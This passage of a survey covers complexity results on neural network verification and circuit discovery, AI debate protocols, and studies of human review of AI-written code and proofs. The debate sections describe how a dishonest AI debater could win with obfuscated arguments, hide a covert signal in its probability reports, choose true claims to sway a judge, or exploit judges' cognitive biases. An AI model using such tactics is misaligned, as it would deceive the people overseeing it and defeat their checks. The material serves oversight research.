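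An alternative is to check only the messages agents actually send. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests each message between negotiating agents against fixed rules while the system runs. This takes less computation because the work grows with the length of one conversation instead of the number of possible joint states, but it cannot find errors in conversations that have not yet happened.

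## Neural networks: verification by input dimension and other parameters

A neural network consists of many simple units, and the number of possible combinations of their states multiplies with each added unit, as it does in a system of components. The most common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

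Verifying a network means proving that its output stays within given bounds for every input in some region. For example, an engineer may want to prove that changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 never changes an image classifier's answer.

### Two cases for every unit

A unit is active if its total is positive. For a fixed pattern of active units, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find its largest output among the inputs that produce this pattern. But n units have 2^n possible patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

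Deciding whether some input violates the bounds is NP-complete. A violating input is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network on it once. Nobody knows of a comparably short kind of certificate that exists for every network without a violation.

Many patterns never occur, however. Consider a network with one input x, three units and this output:

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

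The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but only four occur here, because the thresholds at 0, 1 and 2 divide the line into four intervals.

The number of inputs, d, limits the number of regions in general. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary (a line if d = 2), so n units create at most about n^d regions. For 100 units, the exact maximum is 5,051 regions for d = 2, about 79 million for d = 5 and about 2 × 10^13 for d = 10, compared with 10^30 patterns.

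A two-layer network has one layer of ReLUs followed by a weighted sum. An algorithm can verify it by listing the regions and solving linear programs for each, which takes n^d steps, up to a polynomial factor. In a deeper network, the next layer can divide every region again, so the bound for ℓ layers is n^((ℓ−1)d). For any fixed depth, verification is therefore in XP with d as the parameter.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that neural network verification is W[1]-hard when parameterized by input dimension, even for two layers. Until then, whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) had been open.

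### Turning a graph into a sum of spikes

The proof translates Multicoloured Clique, the search for a clique with one vertex of each of k colours, into a two-layer network with k inputs. Each input represents the chosen vertex of one colour. The output is a sum of spikes like the one above, each of height 1 and made from three units.

Suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The red input produces spikes at 1 and 2 that fall to 0 at a distance of 1/8. The green and blue inputs have similar spikes at their own vertex numbers. Each edge adds a spike that depends on the sum of two inputs. For example, an edge between red 2 and green 8 produces a spike where the red and green inputs add up to 10, and this spike falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

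Froese and colleagues number the vertices so that every pair has a different sum. If the vertices were numbered from 1 to 6, an edge between vertices 1 and 4 would also produce a spike for vertices 2 and 3, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.

If red 2, green 8 and blue 13 form a clique, the input (2, 8, 13) reaches the top of three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, and the output is 6. If the edge between 8 and 13 is missing, the output for the same input is 5. In general, the largest output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph has a multicoloured clique, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

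Inputs between the vertex numbers cannot close this gap. The spikes for one colour never overlap, so each input contributes at most 1 to the output. The edge spikes for each pair of colours never overlap either, so each pair also contributes at most 1. In the example, an output above 5 therefore requires all six contributions to be positive. Each input must then be within 1/8 of a vertex number, so each pair of inputs adds up to within 1/4 of the sum for those two vertices. Only an edge between the two vertices produces a spike there, so all three edges must exist.

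For k = 10, proving that the output never exceeds 54 is the same as proving that the graph has no multicoloured clique of ten vertices. The network has only ten inputs, and it needs three units for each vertex and edge, so its size is proportional to the graph's. The construction is therefore a valid parameterized reduction. Each unit takes at most two inputs and the weights are small, so restricting verification to sparse networks with small weights would not make it easier.

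### The running-time bound without ETH

Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing the regions is essentially optimal. They showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can verify two-layer networks in time f(d)·N^o(d), where N is the length of the network's description. That hypothesis is false, but the k×k Clique Hypothesis now supports the same bound for computable f. The reduction sets d equal to k, so a faster verifier would find cliques in time f(k)·n^o(k), which the k×k Clique Hypothesis rules out.

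The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Neither result rules out a smaller constant in the exponent, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether a running time of n^(cd) is possible for some c below 1.

### One input can be enough

Extra layers make verification harder. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying a network with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard when the parameter is the input dimension d, because ReLU layers can simulate alternating layers of AND and OR gates. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

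A single input is enough because one number can encode many choices. For example, a number with 30 decimal digits can encode ten vertices out of 1,000, with three digits for each vertex. The first layers of the network extract the vertices one at a time, and the later layers test them.

This result depends on very precise inputs. A network that reads one 32-bit number has about four billion possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. Five such numbers have about 10^48 combinations, so finite precision is little help for most networks.

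### Restrictions that make some questions easier

A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a two-layer network always outputs 0, or whether its output is a convex function. Deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is FPT in the input dimension d, taking (d+1)^d steps up to a polynomial factor. For d = 5, (d+1)^d is only 7,776. With three layers, all these questions are hard when d is the parameter.

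Another restriction is to make every weight after the first layer non-negative, which guarantees that the output is convex. This makes it easier to compute the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. With d inputs, 2d linear programs are enough if we measure the input change by adding up the changes in all the inputs, and 2^d are enough if we measure it by the largest change in any one input. For d = 20, that is 40 programs in the first case and about a million in the second.

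The problem's complexity depends on the distance measure. For Euclidean distance, it is W[1]-hard even for two-layer convex networks, but approximating the constant to within a fixed percentage is FPT for these networks.

Froese and colleagues do not find a natural restriction that would make verification easy in general. Verification would be easier if a network had few linear regions and an algorithm could list them quickly, but they say it is unclear whether networks trained on real data have this property.

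### Finding circuits inside a network

Verification treats a network as a function from inputs to outputs. Interpretability researchers also want to know which parts of the network produce a given behaviour. They call such a part a circuit, which here means a subset of units and the connections between them.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses several versions of this search. One is to find at most u units that give the same output as the whole network on a given input when all other units are removed. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but a network with 10,000 units has about 3 × 10^33 subsets of ten units.

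| Question | Complexity | With circuit size u in the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Can u units produce the output without the others? | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Does removing some u units change the output? | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Does fixing some u units at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Can u units impose the output for one input on other inputs, if they keep their values from the first? | NP-complete | W[2]-hard |

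These questions stay hard when the parameter also includes the network's depth, number of outputs and largest weight. Small circuits can therefore be hard to find even in shallow networks. Adding width to the parameter would make trying every subset FPT, because depth and width together bound the size of the whole network.

Finding a circuit that matches the whole network on every possible input is harder still. A single run is no longer enough to check a proposed circuit, because checking is itself a verification problem. Adolfi and colleagues place this search one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. They use this added difficulty to partly explain why circuits that match a network in tests can behave differently on other inputs.

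The search becomes easy if the circuit doesn't have to be minimal. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that produces the right output and contains at least one known unit whose removal changes that output. Suppose we list 10,000 units in any order, and removing all of them changes the output. We can test the network without the first 5,000, then keep halving the range between a number of removals that preserves the output and one that changes it. After at most 14 tests, the two numbers differ by one. Removing the smaller number of units leaves a quasi-minimal circuit, which may still contain thousands of unnecessary units.

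Finding units that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another also takes polynomial time, since we can just run the examples and read off the values. Robustness is FPT with a different parameter, the size of a chosen set H of units. To check whether a network's output for one input survives the removal of any u units from H, we can try all subsets of H, which takes about a million runs if H has 20 units. The number u is not a useful parameter here.

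These hardness results are about worst cases, so trained networks could be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They note that a popular method, which removes components one at a time if the effect is small, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

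Practical verifiers rarely need to consider every activation pattern, because many units cannot switch between active and inactive within the region being checked. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1). If both inputs are between 0 and 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ + 1 is between 0.8 and 1.2, so the unit is always active. If both inputs can range from 0 to 2, the sum ranges from −1 to 3, so the unit may be active or inactive.

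A verifier can pass such bounds from layer to layer and then split what remains into cases. If k units are undecided, there are at most 2^k cases, and the verifier can settle each with linear programs. Verification is therefore FPT with the number of undecided units as the parameter. For k = 20, there are about a million cases, even if the network has a million other units. In the network built from a graph, nearly every unit is undecided because the region must include all the vertex numbers.

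*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine these two steps. The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with an average time limit of just over two minutes per problem. The following benchmarks show the range of sizes.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Problems |
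|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | Test networks with a lattice structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program that searched for counterexamples and then computed bounds, without splitting into cases, solved 1,551, or 46 percent.

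Listing regions could not have produced these results. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and five inputs, so the bound on its number of regions is 50^30, or about 10^51. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs, the bound is far larger. But questions about images usually concern small changes to one picture, and some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel. Under such small changes, many units cannot switch between active and inactive.

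The success rate depends on which problems the organisers included. Participants voted on the benchmarks for the main track, and the team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed several of them. Some proposers removed problems that were too easy, while others kept only networks simple enough for current tools. One benchmark deliberately included 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds each. The largest network in the competition was far smaller than today's leading language models.

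### Checking the verifier

The organisers could check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they had no such test for a claim that a property always holds. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. A false claim that a property holds could therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one such answer from the winner.

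Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision. An input very close to the boundary may therefore violate the property in one calculation but not in the other. The 2026 rules allowed counterexamples whose outputs missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, but these could not overturn another tool's proof.

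Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. A proof could list the cases and, for each one, give a combination of inequalities that rules out a violation. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole region and add up the inequalities. It could compute the bounds on each unit itself, so it would not have to rely on the verifier's count of undecided units. But the proof could still have up to 2^k cases, and the checker would have to go through all of them.

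## Debate between AI systems: cost measured in human judgements

A proof about a neural network can have up to 2^k cases, and a person cannot read a million of them. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to leave the person only one case to check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who could not have answered it alone decides which is right. Each system can win by exposing errors in the other's argument, so the judge should only have to settle their last point of disagreement.

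*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

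If a human judgement takes a minute, a computer can perform 60 billion steps in that time. Researchers studying debate therefore count machine computation and human judgements separately, and try to keep the number of judgements small even when the computation is long. The papers do not use the FPT framework, but their bounds depend on features of the argument that serve as parameters, such as how many levels it has and how easily small errors overturn its conclusion.

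The 2018 proposal showed that debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE. One such problem, from the section on database queries, is deciding whether a statement that alternates "there is" and "for every" is true. One debater, Alice, chooses the "there is" values to make the statement true, and the other, Bob, chooses the "for every" values to make it false. The judge only has to check whether the rest of the statement holds for the chosen values. If the statement is true, Alice can always win, and otherwise Bob can. However, finding the winning choices may take exponential time, and the proposal assumed that the debaters could find them.

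### Checking one step of a written computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed that assumption for computations that Alice can write out in full. Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step.

Suppose the question is whether a lawyer would find at most two of a contract's six clauses ambiguous. The lawyer would find three, but Alice argues for "yes". The rules require her to write down a running total after each clause.

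| Clause | Lawyer's judgement | Correct total | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ambiguous | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | clear | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | ambiguous | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | clear | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | ambiguous | 3 | 2 |

Bob points to clause 4. The lawyer reads that clause and the totals before and after it, finds the clause ambiguous, and sees that the total should have risen, so Alice loses. Alice's last two totals are also wrong, but each follows correctly from the one before, so Bob would lose by pointing to either. If every step were correct, Bob could not win. With 10,000 clauses, the lawyer would still read only one.

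For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs O(T log T) time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the honest debater's work is roughly 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. Under the 2018 proposal, the honest debater's work had no limit, and the number of judgements could grow polynomially with T.

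Bob can find the faulty step only by predicting what the lawyer would decide about each clause. The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict these decisions accurately, and real people judge only the disputed step.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judgements that vary at random. Alice then reports, for each step, the probability that a person would say yes. The number of human judgements needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to these probabilities. If each of them changes by at most ε, the probability of the final result changes by less than K·ε. K is small for an average over many people's answers, but it can be as large as the number of answers if the question is whether an odd number of people said yes.

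The judge now needs O(K²) human judgements, however long the computation is, but the constant is enormous. For K = 1, the published protocol has to detect errors of 1/600 in a probability and requires about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, which is far from practical.

### How few bits a judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate protocol lets a judge determine f by reading only ℓ bits of the input and the transcript. The honest debater must be able to force the right verdict against every opponent. The definition doesn't limit the transcript's length or the debaters' computing power.

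If a circuit with s gates computes f, the judge can decide the debate by reading log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take one bit each. For a circuit with a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

The main theorem is that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions with Debate Query Complexity O(log n), where "/poly" means that the judge also receives an advice string. For one direction, we start with an ordinary debate on a PSPACE problem, which a polynomial-size circuit can judge. Alice then also writes out the circuit's computation, and Bob points to an error in it. For the other direction, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can reach fewer than n^a positions, even if each bit determines where to look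 next. A polynomial-size table can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and the advice string can contain it.

By the same counting, a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, so any function that depends on all n bits of its input requires the judge to read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random reduces this by at most about three bits.

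For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20 bits if the function depends on every bit, though the paper gives this figure for any problem. The guaranteed maximum depends on the size of the circuit that judges the debate, and is 43 bits for a circuit with 10^12 gates.

However, bits differ in how much human judgement they require. Most of the 43 bits only specify where to look, which takes a person almost no effort. Deciding whether a contract clause is ambiguous also produces one bit, but may take an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when some steps require such judgements, and whether it still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited.

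### Flaws that neither side can locate

Writing out every step is impossible for many arguments. A debate can instead follow one branch at a time, as with the proof trees earlier. Alice divides a claim into subclaims, Bob chooses one, and Alice divides that one, until a person can judge what remains. But Bob can win this way only if he knows which subclaim is false.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how debate can fail, after the problem had arisen in experiments. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At least eight of these claims are true, and Bob has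 to pick a false one in each of about 600 rounds. If he chose at random, his probability of success would be about 2 in 10^600, so Alice almost certainly wins with a claim that both debaters know is false.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it because Bob can go through the whole written argument, but here Alice would have to write out a division for every possible factor.

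### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

The prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then chooses a subclaim to continue with and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she gets the direction right, her reward is proportional to Bob's error. At the end, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

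Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that neither debater can find.

But Bob can use the same method against a correct argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, and they are. Bob can give each a 5 percent chance of being false and assume that no two are false together. By his numbers, the conclusion has only a 50 percent chance of being true, yet Alice can't point to an error larger than 5 percentage points in the probability of any subclaim.

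For this reason, the protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win holds only if the argument is stable. A division into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε when each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. If the conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong at once to overturn it, so ρ is below 4.

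Stability restricts the structure of an argument, not its truth or length. An argument that rests on many partly redundant sources of evidence is stable, but a chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for questions of human judgement, since an argument built on many imprecise claims should not depend on every one of them. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still gains no significant advantage. The original theorem contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

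To defeat a dishonest Alice, Bob may need a circuit of size proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where d is the number of levels and η is the advantage Alice may still gain. For fixed d and η, this size has the form f(q)·n, like the running time of an FPT algorithm with parameter q. The factor q·2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10^10 for ten. Because η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice, deep or unstable arguments require larger circuits.

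### Choosing which subclaim to check by its sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same arguments. The protocol depends on a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to stability. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of at least 0, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights.

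With 66 of 99 studies in favour, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of those 66. Giving each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 is enough, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 were in favour, reversing any one of them would change the result, so each would need a weight of 1 and ρ would be 50.

In each round, Alice divides the claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob computes the subclaims' weights. If their total exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

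Bob can catch Alice without knowing where the flaw is. If Alice's conclusion is false but follows from the stated answers, the wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate raises this chance.

The next table compares this with writing out the whole argument, for q = 99 and ρ = 4. Doubly-efficient debate needs one human judgement but requires writing out every subclaim at the lowest level. The sampling protocol uses one judgement per run.

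| Levels | Subclaims to write out | Runs for a 99 percent chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 970,000 | about 290 |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10^9 | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 9 × 10^19 | about 4.8 million |

At three levels, writing everything out is better, because a million machine steps take far fewer resources than 290 human judgements. At ten levels, writing everything out is infeasible, and sampling would be practical only if Bob did most of it himself by predicting the human judgements and showed a person only the run that exposed an error.

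The saving disappears when every subclaim has to be true, as in ordinary mathematical proofs, because ρ then equals q. For a proof tree with five premises per step and ten levels, a challenger who can recognise a false premise needs one pass, while random sampling needs about ten million runs.

The number of human judgements, ρ^d, depends only on the parameters if both ρ and d are parameters. But d usually grows with the logarithm of the argument's size, N = q^d, and then ρ^d = N^(log ρ/log q). For q = 99 and ρ = 4, this is about N^0.3. With q fixed, the exponent grows with ρ, as in an XP algorithm.

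Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is optimal for each individual argument, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ, any protocol that uses only people's judgements, with no information about how they arrive at them, needs on the order of ρ^d queries. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, so this count includes Bob's predictions and does not imply that people must answer ρ^d questions.

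The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee. Honest play is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy that defeats a dishonest Alice depends on how Alice plays, and the guarantee holds only on average over questions.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that two AI systems may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful, so it gives protocols that use only one. These protocols require a similar condition, that the computation's result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If a step tolerates errors in any 10 percent of its answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most 10.

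### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

The theorems guarantee that honest debaters can win, but many honest arguments may win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can choose among these arguments to pursue another aim while the verdict remains correct.

Their example uses the protocol for varying judgements, which tolerates small errors in the probabilities that Alice reports. Alice could shift every report slightly up or down, depending on some hidden fact. Each report would be acceptable, but over many rounds the pattern would reveal the fact to anyone reading the transcript. The amount of information revealed grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift. More worryingly, a debater could choose among true claims to influence what the judge believes about something else.

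As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues suggest that the judge also test whether the reports deviate persistently over several rounds. This takes more work and limits only this kind of signal. Reading less of the transcript also helps, because a judge who reads 43 bits of it can learn at most 43 bits from it. People who read the whole debate lose that protection.

### Judges who make mistakes

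When a protocol reduces a long argument to one judgement, the verdict depends on that judgement. Having several judges vote can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a misconception the judges share. For example, five independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach a correct majority 94 percent of the time.

Systematic mistakes are especially dangerous because a debater chooses which step the judge sees. Suppose people misjudge 1 percent of the steps in a correct argument of 10,000 steps. A dishonest Bob who can predict one of these roughly 100 mistakes could win almost every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random variation in judgements but leave open whether debate can work when judges are reliably wrong about some questions.

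Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can exploit such weaknesses. They had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

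Debate can still improve judgements overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer. Combining votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, while letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

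Replacing people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. When the judges were not instructed to hold any beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. Carro and colleagues also report that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that training with debate makes models exploit flaws in their reward less often than standard training on AI feedback does. In another experiment they cite, debaters learned to exploit the judge.

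These experiments used short, free-form debates in which judges read everything. They show how people respond to competing arguments but do not test protocols that direct the judge to a single step.

### Judges who lack knowledge

The theory assumes that a judge could check any single step but lacks the time to check them all. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's advantage probably lies more in facts it has learned about the world than in computing power. Even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone problems in PSPACE. If the disputed step depends on a fact that the judge doesn't know, making the step shorter won't help the judge check it.

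The protocols still work if the judge can look the fact up, because their theorems also allow a step to consult a search engine, a sensor or another outside source. Experiments partly support this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can beat a single adviser when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge has not seen. The gains are smaller when the judge's only disadvantage is being a weaker model. But if an AI system has inferred a fact from millions of examples, there may be no passage to quote.

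Lechner and colleagues also object that earlier theory assumes the judge's standards are known, but debaters in training have to learn them from the judge's verdicts. They construct cases where two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. In the cooperative version, Bob raises objections to help the judge reach the right conclusion, not to win.

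Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples. For every constant m above 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with m mistakes when the judge is perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to m·k. The debaters' error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's, however long training lasts, whereas in ordinary learning the error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels.

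## Which parameters could stay small when people check AI work

Debate protocols limit human work when an argument has few levels and tolerates small errors. But people check most AI output by reading it, without a protocol, and AI systems write faster than people can read. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers, found that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, which is consistent with a bottleneck at the steps people do.

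Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which others can review before merging. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of AI-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50 percent to roughly 12 percent by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones.

Six features of an output could serve as the parameter k for checking it. A useful parameter would be small in real work, measurable by the checker before starting, and hard for the generator to manipulate.

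| Candidate for k | How a checker can measure it in advance | How a generator can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the specification | Expand the definitions and count the lines | Add needless definitions, unless the checker wrote the specification |
| Depth of the argument | Trace the longest chain of references | Add empty steps, or pack several steps into one |
| Number of interacting parts | Count files or modules, though this misses hidden interactions | Merge parts, or connect them through shared data |
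| Treewidth of the dependencies among claims | Verify a tree decomposition that the generator supplies | Add references between distant claims |
| Points that need human judgement | Count the assumptions, if a program checks everything else | Leave a debatable choice unmarked |
| Size of the change from something verified | Compare the old and new versions | Pad the change, or split it into many small ones |

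### Specification length and depth

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four AI-written Lean libraries with three in which people review contributions, including Mathlib, Lean's main library. The median length of a theorem statement ranges from 44 to 49 words and symbols across the AI-written libraries and from 31 to 35 across the others, so a typical statement is short in both groups.

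The definitions behind a statement can be a bigger problem. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert reviewed about 5,000 lines of AI-written Lean and found that the definitions were the weakest part. The code had dozens of very specific definitions, many of them unnecessary.

The median theorem in Mathlib depends on a chain of 15 references within its own area of mathematics, compared with 3 to 9 in the other six libraries, not counting anything a library takes from Mathlib. AI-written proofs also contain more intermediate claims, averaging 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. A short chain of references can therefore include long proofs. AI may not be the only cause of the extra claims, since Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 per theorem.

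An intermediate claim can shorten a proof that uses it several times, but some intermediate claims only add length. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that 40 percent of OpenAI's Lean proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent of Mathlib's.

### Interacting parts and treewidth

Most code changes touch few files. In *PR4Code* (2026), 75 percent of pull requests in Java projects and 70 percent in Python projects changed only one or two files. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 Java pull requests written with AI agents with 95,759 written by people. In both groups, the median pull request changed three Java files.

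However, a change can affect files that it doesn't touch. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on AI-written pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change. The odds of such a comment were 35 percent higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. Even knowing exactly how many parts interact would not guarantee an easy check, because reachability is probably not FPT in the number of components.

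No one appears to have published measurements of treewidth for the dependencies among claims in AI-written work. Thorup's bound covers only the paths that execution can take through a program. Asher and Pellegrino's data give an indirect hint that the treewidth could be small. In two of the four AI-written libraries, definitions and theorems used exactly once make up at least half of the text, compared with a third in Mathlib. Most of these single-use definitions and theorems form chains, which have treewidth 1.

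A few facts that every claim relies on would not raise the treewidth much. Adding one such fact to every bag of a tree decomposition raises the width by one, so ten of them raise the treewidth by at most ten. But if 400 claims are arranged in a 20-by-20 grid and each is linked by references to its neighbors, the treewidth is 20.

Treewidth hardly matters for checking a finished formal proof, because a program can check each step separately. Small treewidth could help when a checker has to decide whether many uncertain claims, such as the forecasts in a business plan, can all be true together. If each claim has two possible values, a decomposition of width 20 needs a table of up to about two million rows for each bag, which a computer can easily process but a person can't.

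### Human judgements and the size of a change

The number of human judgements can be small even when the output is long. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that was used to translate the paper itself into about 26,000 lines of Lean. The tool lists each theorem's assumptions next to the matching ones in the paper, so an author can confirm them one by one without reading the proofs.

Ordinary code comes with no such list. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes reviewing changes to Apache DataFusion, a program for running database queries, and still seeing a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has. A checker can't count the points that need judgement in such a change, because nobody marked the mistaken choice as a choice.

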